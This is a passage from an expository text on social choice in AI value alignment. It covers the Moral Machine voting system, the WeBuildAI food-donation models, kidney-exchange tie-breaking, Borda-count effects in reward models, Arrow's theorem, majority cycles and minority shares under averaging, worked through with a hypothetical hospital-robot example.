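The voting system still takes gender, fitness and status into account, because its 20 types of character differ in these features. It also turns a slight preference into a fixed rule. Suppose the average weight for sparing a woman is 0.01 higher than for sparing a man. The summary model then predicts that people would save the woman 50.4% of the time, but a car that picks the option with the highest score would always save her when the groups are otherwise equal.

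### Whether to settle ethics by survey

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and some countries had far more of them than others. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so an average over all voters would give the country with the most respondents more than 4,400 times the influence of the country with the fewest. This matters because priorities vary between regions. Visitors from a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and visitors from Latin America and some French-influenced countries had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not be representative. They say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word, and hope that governments will hold public consultations.

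Other critics object to the method itself. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) wrote to *Nature* under the title "'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking". LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers misuse philosophers' thought experiments when they use them to validate decision algorithms. If LaCroix is right, high accuracy on these dilemmas is weak evidence that a car would behave ethically.

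According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a critic named Etienne objects that visitors gave their first reactions instead of reasoned judgments, and that combining many uninformed beliefs doesn't produce reasoned knowledge. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or may have answered too quickly, but believe that much of this noise cancels out. Random errors can cancel out, but a bias that most visitors share does not, such as the preference for high-status characters that many of them rejected when they used the sliders. The researchers also mention a food-donation project in which the voters were a few dozen well-informed people with a direct interest in the outcome, so the method doesn't have to rely on anonymous visitors.

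Etienne also argues that a machine is not a moral agent, so nobody is clearly responsible for its ethical decisions. In the voting system, no single voter chose what the car does in a particular crash. But the designers chose the features, the voters and the method of averaging, and can be asked to justify those choices.

The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* argues that people should settle moral disagreements through democratic participation, not by adding up preferences. It also points out that real cars face risks, such as a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner, and that weighing them requires knowing how much more important it is to spare one than the other. The Moral Machine's dilemmas, however, presented every death as certain, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge.

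Fitted weights can't easily fill this gap, because they partly measure how consistent people are. Noothigattu and colleagues make a related point about a system for allocating kidneys. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

The designers present their system as a first step. "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment," one of them, Ariel Procaccia, told The Outline. They want legal and ethical principles to take priority and the vote to decide only the cases that these principles leave open. This would change the result considerably in Germany, where an ethics commission proposed in 2017 that cars should make no distinction based on personal features such as age. A car that followed this rule would have to give a girl and an elderly woman the same weight, even though sparing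 the young is one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. The vote could still help decide whether a car should sacrifice a few people to save many, which the commission left open.

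## Voting by models of stakeholders in food donation and kidney exchange

Noothigattu and Procaccia, two of the voting system's designers, also worked on a project in Pittsburgh whose voters had to live with the results, unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, who judged crashes they would almost certainly never face. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff called dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations.

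The norms "send food where the need is greatest" and "don't make volunteers drive far" often conflict in these choices. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the shortest trips favour recipients whose clients need the food less.

### A model for each person

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors. Interviews had shown which features of a recipient mattered to people, including travel time, the number of clients, the poverty rate and income of their neighbourhood, and the time since the last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have been clues to the clients' race, gender or age.

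Most participants described their priorities in two ways. They first chose one recipient from each of 40 to 50 random pairs, and the researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers, as in the Moral Machine system. Participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each feature. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.

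To check the models, the researchers had participants answer 50 new questions. They then showed each person graphs of their fitted model and their handwritten rule, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who completed this step, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. *WeBuildAI* gives test results for 14 of them. On average, the fitted models predicted 83% of the new answers and the handwritten rules 78%. The fitted models' accuracy varied more, from 56% to 94%, and the person whose fitted model scored 56% had a handwritten rule that scored 80%.

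Participants did not always choose the model that matched more of their answers. One man from a recipient organisation preferred his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, to a fitted model that matched 90%. He thought policy should follow principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member's rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but the model fitted to her choices between pairs favoured short trips, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She decided the fitted model was closer to what mattered in practice. So one person's priorities can depend on the form of the question, and averaging her two models would have hidden the conflict from her.

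Writing a rule also helped some people resolve inconsistencies in their choices. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, but decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't count. A hospital could also ask a porter who makes inconsistent choices to write a rule.

### How the models vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged their proposals and divided each group's share equally among its members:

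| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member therefore has as much influence as five people from recipient organisations. Participants gave staff the most weight because staff know the whole operation, and even the donors thought donors should have little weight. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. The researchers relied on recipient organisations to represent them, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

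Suppose three pantries could take a donation. One is near, one is far away in a poor area, and one is in between in both distance and poverty. Staff rank them near, middle, far. Recipient organisations and donors rank them far, middle, near, and volunteers rank them middle, near, far. The middle pantry scores 46 + 24 + 11 + 2 × 19 = 119 points, the near one 111 and the far one 70. The middle pantry wins although only the volunteers, with 19% of the votes, put it first. The real system shows the 12 highest-scoring recipients to the dispatcher, who makes the final decision. This list often contained no group's first choice.

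### The effect on allocations

Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the system's choices with those of the dispatchers:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal shares, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
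| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting models spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and slightly shortened the trips. Voting probably contributed less to the evenness than to the shift towards poorer areas. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so considering every recipient could account for much of the gain in evenness. The researchers think dispatchers tended to remember recipients they had used recently.

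In the replay, the system considered only recipients that were open and took the type of food being donated. But a replay can't show whether those recipients would have accepted the donations or whether volunteers would have signed up for the trips.

### Why Borda count tolerates wrong predictions

A model that predicts 83% of someone's choices will get parts of their ranking wrong. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) asks which voting rules would give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true rankings. It assumes that each voter has their own true ranking and that the predicted ranking is a noisy copy of it, drawn from the Mallows model. Large errors are rare in this model. The probability that an option lands at least s places too high is at most φ^s / (1 − φ), and the same limit applies to landing too low. If φ is 0.25, the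 probability that an option lands five or more places too high is at most 0.13%.

In a Borda count, an option that drops one place on one ballot loses one point, which has little effect on its average score over many ballots. Kahng and colleagues prove that if the average scores of two options on the true ballots are far enough apart, the probability that the predicted ballots reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The gap has to be larger when the predictions are less accurate.

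Under majority rule, swapping two neighbours in a voter's predicted ranking can reverse that voter's choice between them. Suppose 60% of voters rank X first and Y second among ten recipients, and 40% rank Y first and X last. With φ = 0.25, the models swap two neighbours in a ranking 20% of the time but almost never swap the top and bottom of the list. So X beats Y on only 60% × 80% = 48% of the predicted ballots, and the majority now prefers Y. With many voters, this reversal is almost certain. The Borda scores barely change. Y averages 8.4 points and X 5.4 on the true ballots, compared with about 8.2 and 5.3 on the predicted ones.

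Kahng and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such errors can change the result under any rule that follows the majorities whenever they form no cycle, such as the Copeland rule. But in the example, Borda count ranks Y above X even with perfect predictions, although 60% of voters prefer X. The theorem gives reason to expect Borda count to pick the same winner from predicted and true ballots, but it doesn't show whether that winner should win.

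The 412 Food Rescue system also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Kahng and colleagues put its accuracy at about 90%, but the later test found 83%. Their simulations used 100 voters with equal weight, whereas three people share 46% of the votes in the 412 system, so errors cancel out only about as well as they would with 12 equal voters. The models may also share an error, since several participants preferred medium-sized organisations and a model with a single weight for size can't represent that.

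### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange is for patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's donor. Software searches for the set of swaps, called a matching, that gives the most patients a kidney. Several matchings may tie, and which patients get kidneys may then depend on how the software happens to search.

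In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break these ties. They first asked 100 online workers which features of patients should count. The most common answers were age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 workers then judged all 28 pairs of eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before the diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

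The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 answers. Each patient's score is e raised to the power of the patient's fitted weight, so if one patient's score is three times another's, the model predicts that people will choose the first patient three times as often as the second. The 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness scored 1. The same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

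The software first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the matching of at least that size with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients got a kidney with or without this tie-breaker. The rate was about the same for all eight patient types without it, but with it, patients of the highest-scoring type were matched nearly twice as often as those of the lowest. Nearly all of the change affected pairs with a blood type O patient or a blood type AB donor, which are the hardest to match.

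### Choice probabilities and the value of a patient

The scores of 1 and 0.24 mean that the model predicts people will choose the first patient 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues warn that they don't mean the first patient's life is worth four times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues had made the same point about a 90% preference, which gives one option a score nine times as high as the other's. The percentage measures only how reliably people choose one patient, even if their preference is slight.

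If two patients differ only in that one would live a week longer after the transplant, almost everyone might choose that patient, which would make the ratio of the scores enormous though only a week of life is at stake. If a choice is hard because each patient has a strong claim, people may split evenly, and the ratio will be 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a similar example about chatbots in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

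The misreading could lead to more deaths if the software used the scores to decide how many patients to save. Four young light drinkers with cancer in remission have scores that add up to 0.94, so software that maximised the total score would save one patient with a score of 1 instead of all four. Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties because their survey never asked people to compare different numbers of patients, such as two of one type against three of another. Answers to such questions would give evidence about relative value, just as corridors with different numbers of sleeping bays do for the porters.

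Even in a tie, the size of the scores can matter. Suppose one matching saves the highest- and lowest-scoring types and another saves two patients of the second-highest type. The first matching wins, 1.003 to 0.47. If the scores were in the same order but evenly spaced from 1 down to 0.993, the second would win, 1.998 to 1.993. When Freedman and colleagues tried evenly spaced scores in their simulations, the results hardly changed, probably because most tied matchings differed by only one patient, in which case only the order of the scores matters.

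To address this, Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much they would pay for the better of two replies. They collected more than 25,000 such answers from five people. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same units used in the test. Using money to compare patients would also be objectionable, and asking about numbers of patients would avoid this problem.

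### What separate ballots preserve

The kidney scores combine the judgments of 289 people before the software makes any decision, much as the Moral Machine system averages its visitors' weight vectors. The food system keeps all 23 models separate and has them vote on each donation, so someone with very large weights has no more influence than the ballot allows. The models can also take different forms, so a handwritten rule with thresholds can vote alongside a weighted sum, even though there would be no obvious way to average the two.

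Separate ballots also show who disagrees. Next to each recommended recipient, the dispatcher sees how each group ranked it on average and how close its score came to the maximum. Staff who compared the models were surprised that volunteers' priorities varied widely, because they had assumed volunteers cared most about travel time. The staff also disagreed among themselves about the size of organisations. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to income and poverty. This may be uncomfortable for the organisation, but it is useful information that a single averaged model would have hidden.

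Ballots lose some information too. A ranking doesn't show how much a voter prefers the first choice to the second. Borda count always gives them a one-point difference, so, like choice probabilities, it can't measure value. Separate voting is also slower. The food system takes about five seconds per donation, which is too slow for a decision in a car crash.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried a compromise for the kidney data. Her model describes the workers' weights with a normal distribution, and the software draws a new set of weights from it for each pair that joins the exchange. Some draws favour patients whom most people would rank lower. She then measured where the patients who received kidneys stood in the rankings drawn for their donors, from 1 (best) to 8. The median rank was 3.24, compared with 3.66 for the single set of scores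 and 4.06 for no priorities. This test favours the new method, because the software optimised for the same random rankings that the test used.

### What became of the two systems

Lee and colleagues built their tool into 412 Food Rescue's own software and planned a field trial. Procaccia's (2026) university lecture, *Social Choice and AI*, still presents the tool as a worked example, with the results from historical data. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, and Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* quotes a user who says it helps spread donations to newer or underserved organisations. It is unclear whether the voting models influenced that feature. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* argues that dispatchers' local knowledge should come first because they may know, for example, that rain has made a shelter unusually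 full.

The idea of letting models vote has spread further than the tool. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same Borda procedure for AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute, with each contributor's part ranking the options. The researchers did not implement this form of governance.

Freedman and colleagues called the kidney tie-breaker a proof of concept and advised against using its scores in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders to take part first, with expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. At the time, a committee set the priorities in the US national exchange. The interviews about kidney patients suggest that even a model of a stakeholder can capture a view that the person is about to revise.

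## Pooled comparisons and majority cycles

The kidney tie-breaker pooled everyone's answers in one Bradley-Terry model. Developers of language models do something similar on a larger scale. Raters read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which scores replies, to these choices, then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Raters may apply different norms. One may prefer the reply that answers the question more fully, while another prefers the one that leaves out dangerous details. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting a single score treats such disagreements as noise around a shared truth, but in effect settles them by a voting rule.

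### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score.

Suppose 51 porters rank the norms T, Q, D and 49 rank them Q, D, T. T wins every majority vote, 51 to 49 against Q and 51 to 49 against D. The Borda count gives a different order:

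| Norm | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| T | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| D | 0 | 49 | 49 |

If each of the three conflicts is equally common in the log, the fitted weight of Q is 0.71 higher than that of T, and the weight of T is 0.80 higher than that of D. The model predicts that Q prevails over T 67% of the time, although most porters put T first.

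This is because, in the best fit, each norm's predicted chances of prevailing over its rivals must add up to the same total as its observed shares. For Q, the predictions are 0.67 against T and 0.82 against D, and the observed shares are 0.49 and 1.00. Both pairs add up to 1.49, which is Q's Borda score per porter. Comparing each norm with itself as well adds 0.5 to every total and gives all the norms the same list of rivals. The predicted total then depends only on a norm's own weight and rises with it, so the norm with the most Borda points must have the highest weight. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this argument back to Zermelo.

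Putting Q first is defensible because it moves the first choice of 51 porters down one place, whereas putting T first would give 49 porters their last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options, and report the standard criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. But a hospital that fits one set of weights has chosen the Borda count, probably without knowing it. Preparing the data differently would result in a different rule. Many developers collect several answers about each pair and keep only the majority's. In the resulting log, T always beats Q and D, so the fit puts T first.

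Porters who know about the rule can also exploit it. If the 51 pretend to rank D above Q, the totals become 102 for T, 100 for D and 98 for Q, and T wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show the effect of pooling in a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters picked the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving harmful help. A model fitted only to the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for a model fitted only to the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for a model fitted to both.

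Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that the raters were applying different norms. When they judged each reply by the bottom of its range, the better of two versions scored the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of cases. It was slightly less accurate than the pooled model at identifying the more helpful reply to harmless prompts (66.2% against 68.2%).

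The theorem also depends on each option having its own free score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count can overrule a majority but never a unanimous preference. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, so raising one reply's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model can rank one reply above another that every rater prefers, because other comparisons have more influence on the parameters. The hospital would run the same risk if it described routes by a few features and fitted one weight to each.

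### How often each conflict comes up

The floor plan and the timetable determine which norms conflict, so some conflicts will appear in the hospital's log more often than others. With the same 51 and 49, if no route ever forces a choice between Q and D, the log contains only T's conflicts, and T wins both kinds 51 to 49. The fit then puts T first, 0.04 ahead of both Q and D.

If a few conflicts between Q and D enter the log, Q's weight rises because Q wins all of them. Q's weight equals T's when there is one such conflict for every 48 of each of the other kinds, and exceeds it when there are more. The porters agree completely about Q and D, yet how often that conflict occurs determines how the robot resolves T against Q, on which they are almost evenly split.

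Halpern and colleagues state a more general version of the theorem, in which an option's Borda score is its chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the distribution that produced the comparisons. The hospital could give each conflict the same total weight in the fit, however often it occurs, but the result would then depend on how the hospital lists its norms. Suppose 70 porters rank T, Q, D and 30 rank Q, D, T, so that T leads Q by 140 points to 130. A committee then splits D into two norms, one about patients in bed and one about patients in corridors, and every porter ranks the two next to each other. T now has 210 points and Q has 230, although no porter has changed their mind.

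Language models make this problem worse because they can produce many versions of essentially the same reply. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives each reply less weight the more close neighbours it has. If each half of D counted as half a norm, T would lead again by 140 to 130. Someone still has to decide how similar two options must be to count as neighbours.

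### A cycle that looks like indifference

The three equal groups from the earlier Condorcet cycle rank the norms T, Q, D; Q, D, T; and D, T, Q, so majorities of two to one prefer T to Q, Q to D, and D to T. Every norm has the same number of Borda points, so the fitted weights are all equal, as they would be for a hospital where every porter tossed a coin.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* why no weights can do better. Odds of two to one require a weight difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 between T and Q, between Q and D, and between D and T. These differences would sum to 2.08, but (w(T) − w(Q)) + (w(Q) − w(D)) + (w(D) − w(T)) is zero for any weights. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that avoid this limit by scoring pairs of options instead of individual options.

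The hospital can detect the problem by keeping a separate count for each conflict. The fitted model predicts an even split every time. If each answer were a fair coin flip, the 60 answers to one conflict would split 40 to 20 less than 1% of the time.

An unbalanced log can turn the cycle into a clear but arbitrary order. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider data in which one of the three comparisons is missing. If the log contains no conflicts between D and T, the fit ranks T first, Q second and D third. It predicts that T prevails over D 80% of the time, although two thirds of the porters prefer D. If the conflicts between T and Q are missing instead, Q comes first. Even if conflicts between D and T are half as common as the others, T comes first, though by only 0.17.

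A cycle can also disappear because the data are too coarse. Suppose the log records a broken Q and a broken D both as a disturbed patient. T wins two thirds of its conflicts with Q and one third of those with D, so it wins half of its conflicts with the merged norm. Only two norms remain, so they can't form a cycle, but the hospital can no longer tell Q and D apart. Dong and colleagues prove that describing the options in more detail reduces this loss of information but can expose more cycles that no single score fits. In their tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

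### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule could combine the porters' rankings without such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that this is impossible if the rule has to meet a few modest conditions. Suppose there are at least three norms and a finite number of porters, at least two. No rule that turns the porters' rankings into one ranking of the norms, possibly with ties, meets all four of these conditions:

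- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every porter ranks one norm above another, so does the result.
- The order of two norms in the result depends only on how each porter orders those two.
- No single porter's strict preferences always prevail.

A simpler version, for rules that treat all porters alike and all norms alike, has a short proof. Because the rule considers two norms at a time, it must resolve every two-to-one split in the same way. For the three equal groups, following the majority puts T above Q, Q above D and D above T, which isn't a ranking. Following the minority gives the same cycle in reverse, so the rule must declare a tie. If the groups instead rank the norms T, Q, D; Q, T, D; and T, D, Q, then T against Q and Q against D are both two-to-one splits, so the rule ties all three norms. But every porter ranks T above D, so the second condition requires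 the rule to rank T above D. Arrow's theorem reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the rule treats everyone alike, as long as nobody is a dictator.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to the people whose judgments train language models. The Borda count fails the third condition because the order of T and Q in the result changed when the 51 porters moved D above Q, even though no porter changed the order of T and Q. Pairwise majority fails because it can produce a cycle, which isn't a ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the porters' weights, since averaging uses the size of each porter's preferences as well as their order. However, averaging can give the most consistent people more influence, as in the Moral Machine system.

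### Ways to settle a cycle

The rules for settling a cycle differ most clearly when the groups are unequal. Suppose 40 porters rank T over Q over D, 35 rank Q over D over T, and 25 rank D over T over Q. Then T beats Q by 65 to 35, Q beats D by 75 to 25, and D beats T by 60 to 40.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| One set of fitted weights (Borda count) | Q, T, D |
| Closest single ranking (Kemeny) | T, Q, D |
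| Dropping the weakest majority (Ranked Pairs) | T, Q, D |
| Returning the tied set | T, Q and D, in no order |
| Random choice that no rival beats | T 50%, D 30%, Q 20% |

**The closest single ranking.** The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences across all porters, just as the earlier search did with logged choices. Here it picks T, Q, D, which agrees with 180 of 300 preferences. The next best ranking, Q, D, T, agrees with 170.

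Ranked Pairs, a method by Nicolaus Tideman, accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it skips the smallest majority, D over T.

Ranked Pairs and Kemeny always agree on three norms, but with four, one rule can put first the norm that the other puts last. Suppose 100 porters also consider F, "keep the floors clean", and the majorities are T over Q by 60 to 40, Q over D by 59 to 41, D over T by 58 to 42, Q over F by 57 to 43, F over T by 56 to 44, and D over F by 51 to 49. Ranked Pairs accepts T over Q first, so it later skips D over T and F over T, and its ranking is T, Q, D, F. Kemeny overrules only T over Q, because this contradicts fewer of the porters' judgments than overruling the other two, and its ranking is Q, D, F, T. *p-orderings* (2025) shows that both rules belong to one family, in which Ranked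 Pairs is the extreme case. If you raise the margins of the overruled majorities to a high enough power before adding them up, the largest margin outweighs all the others together, and the ranking with the smallest total is the one from Ranked Pairs.

**Returning the tied set.** The hospital could also accept that the porters' majorities don't pick a single norm, and return the smallest group of norms in which every member beats every norm outside the group. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, the options always divide in exactly one way into ordered levels. Each level is a single option or a cycle, and every option beats all those on lower levels. This avoids inventing preferences, but it doesn't help a robot choose between T, Q and D, so someone else has to decide.

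**Choosing at random.** Suppose that on one trip the robot can keep only one of the three norms. A maximal lottery picks the norm at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice beats the lottery on average. Pásztor and colleagues give the probabilities for three groups like these. Each norm's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Q beats D by 50 points, so T gets 50%. T beats Q by 30, so D gets 30%, and D beats T by 20, so Q gets 20%. We can check this by comparing the lottery with always keeping Q. The lottery keeps T 50% of the time, and 65% of porters prefer T to Q. It keeps D 30% of the time, and 25% prefer D to Q. It keeps Q the remaining 20% of the time, which counts as an even split. The total is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the two choices are equally popular. The same is true of always keeping T or always keeping D.

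If one norm beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the 49 porters who put T last would never get their way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated five raters whose rankings matched the pattern of the five porters' rankings described at the start. Standard pooling produced a model that chose the Borda winner almost every time, while training based on maximal lotteries produced one that chose the option most raters put first.

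Halpern and colleagues also report a theoretical argument for lotteries. Comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, so any rule may pick an option that leaves people much less satisfied on average than the best option would. When each rater gives a single comparison, the worst case for a maximal lottery is about as good as any rule can guarantee.

However, a lottery can treat two identical nights differently, which would be hard to explain to a patient. Pásztor and colleagues also consider randomness undesirable where people need consistency, and train a language model to give a first answer and then improve on it. In a cycle, the first answer is the option with the narrowest worst defeat, which here is T. If the user rejects it, the second answer is the option that beats it, and so on round the cycle. With three equal groups, a user is certain to see their favourite within three answers,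 compared with a 70% chance from three independent random draws. This works for a chatbot that serves one user at a time, but the porters share one robot.

### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, scores assigned to the options can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. In a simulation with three options, they divided a population at random among the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the resulting mixtures had a cycle. For any fixed number of raters from three upwards, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. (Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this result as depending on a growing number of raters.) The result holds if raters rank the options completely at random, and also if some options are more popular than others, up to a fixed limit.

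Much of this comes from how quickly the number of triples grows. Three options form one triple, but 20 form 1,140. Even if only 1% of triples were cyclic, 20 replies to a prompt would contain about 11 cyclic triples. A language model can produce any number of replies, so the theorem is relevant to its developers, but it has little bearing on a hospital with three norms. The theorem also doesn't show that the cycles involve the best options, although Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of one option beating all others also falls towards zero. With three raters, that chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of options.

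The model of random rankings also leaves out what people have in common. Majorities can't form a cycle if there is one norm among the three, such as keeping a distance from patients, that no porter ranks last. The three equal groups don't meet this condition, because each norm comes last for a third of the porters.

Estimates of how often cycles occur vary widely depending on who or what votes. Pásztor and colleagues collected 20 replies to each prompt and found at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. The voters were five fitted models, each for a different quality, such as correctness or brevity. These models matched the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so errors may have caused some of the cycles. Most of the affected prompts had few cycles. A third of all prompts had between one and nine, and about 6% had 100 or more.

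*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated language models as candidates and performance measures, including accuracy, speed and length of output, as voters. On an exam benchmark, it found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but it counted a subject if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. Conflicting measures are more like conflicting norms than like a group of people who share a culture.

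Cycles seem to be rarer when people vote. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and in 73.6% of them one option beat every other. In 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, one candidate beat every other. These figures don't measure cycles directly, because a poll may lack an overall winner due to a tie, which is common when few people vote, and a poll with an overall winner may still have a cycle among the losers.

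Language models' own stated preferences can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to a mixture of several consistent orderings rather than to noise around one. It fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, with some answers given at random, and simulations show that the method reliably recovers up to four orderings but not five. A mixture of three types of porter would likewise reproduce every two-to-one majority in the hospital, but the types couldn't be identified from a pooled log because it doesn't record which answers came from the same porter.

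None of these datasets records people choosing between everyday norms, so the hospital has to look at its own counts. It should also allow for chance, because if the porters are evenly split on all three conflicts, a quarter of such logs will still show a cycle. Asking more porters should bring those splits closer to even, whereas a real cycle will become clearer.

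## What minority rankings get from averaging, turn-taking and vetoes

Suppose 14 of the hospital's 20 porters always put T first and the other six always put Q first. If the robot follows the majority in each conflict, the six never get their way. Averaging everyone's weights, as the Moral Machine system does, seems fairer to them because their weights affect the result. How much they gain depends on how far their priorities are from the majority's.

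### The minority's share under averaging

Feffer and colleagues calculated this for two groups, each made up of people who think alike, with every weight vector scaled to length 1. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with the weight of T measured to the right and the weight of Q measured upward. The difference between two routes is also an arrow, which shows how much more punctual and how much quieter the first route is than the second. A group prefers the first route if this arrow points less than 90° away from the group's own.

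If the two groups' arrows are β degrees apart, they disagree when the difference falls in either of two opposite wedges, each β degrees wide. Feffer and colleagues assume that differences point in every direction equally often, so the groups disagree on 2β/360, or β/180, of all choices. The average arrow lies between the two, at an angle φ from the majority's. It departs from the majority on φ/180 of all choices, and in each of those it agrees with the minority. Therefore

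minority's share of disputes = φ / β, where tan φ = α sin β / (1 − α + α cos β)

and α is the minority's share of the population. If 14 porters care only about T and six only about Q, the arrows are perpendicular and the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Then tan φ = 0.3/0.7, φ is 23.2°, and the six win 23.2/90, or 26%, of disputes. Other angles give these results for a 30% minority:

| Angle between the groups | Choices they dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All choices that suit the minority |
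|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The lower rows don't apply to the porters unless some of them want a norm broken. If nobody gives a norm a negative weight, the angle can't exceed 90°, so a 30% minority wins at least 26% of disputes and a 5% minority at least 3.3%. Wider angles arise when one group wants what another wants to avoid, for example when some people would have a car sacrifice pedestrians and others its passengers.

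The 26% also depends on conflicts varying in size. With average weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the robot keeps T whenever the choice is between one late delivery and one disturbed bay. It takes the quiet route only when the short one would disturb at least three bays. If nearly all conflicts are between one late delivery and one disturbed bay, the six win almost none of them. But they do win the conflicts in which the short route would disturb the most bays, so patients benefit on the nights when that route is loudest.

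Averaging can give an abhorrent view more influence than its share of supporters would suggest. Suppose 95 of 100 porters give no weight to patients' nationality, and five would rather disturb foreigners. The average weight is small but not zero, so the robot disturbs the foreign patients every time two routes are otherwise equal. The majority doesn't outvote the five, because it has no preference in those cases. To prevent this, the hospital has to remove nationality from the features before averaging.

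### Exaggerated weights

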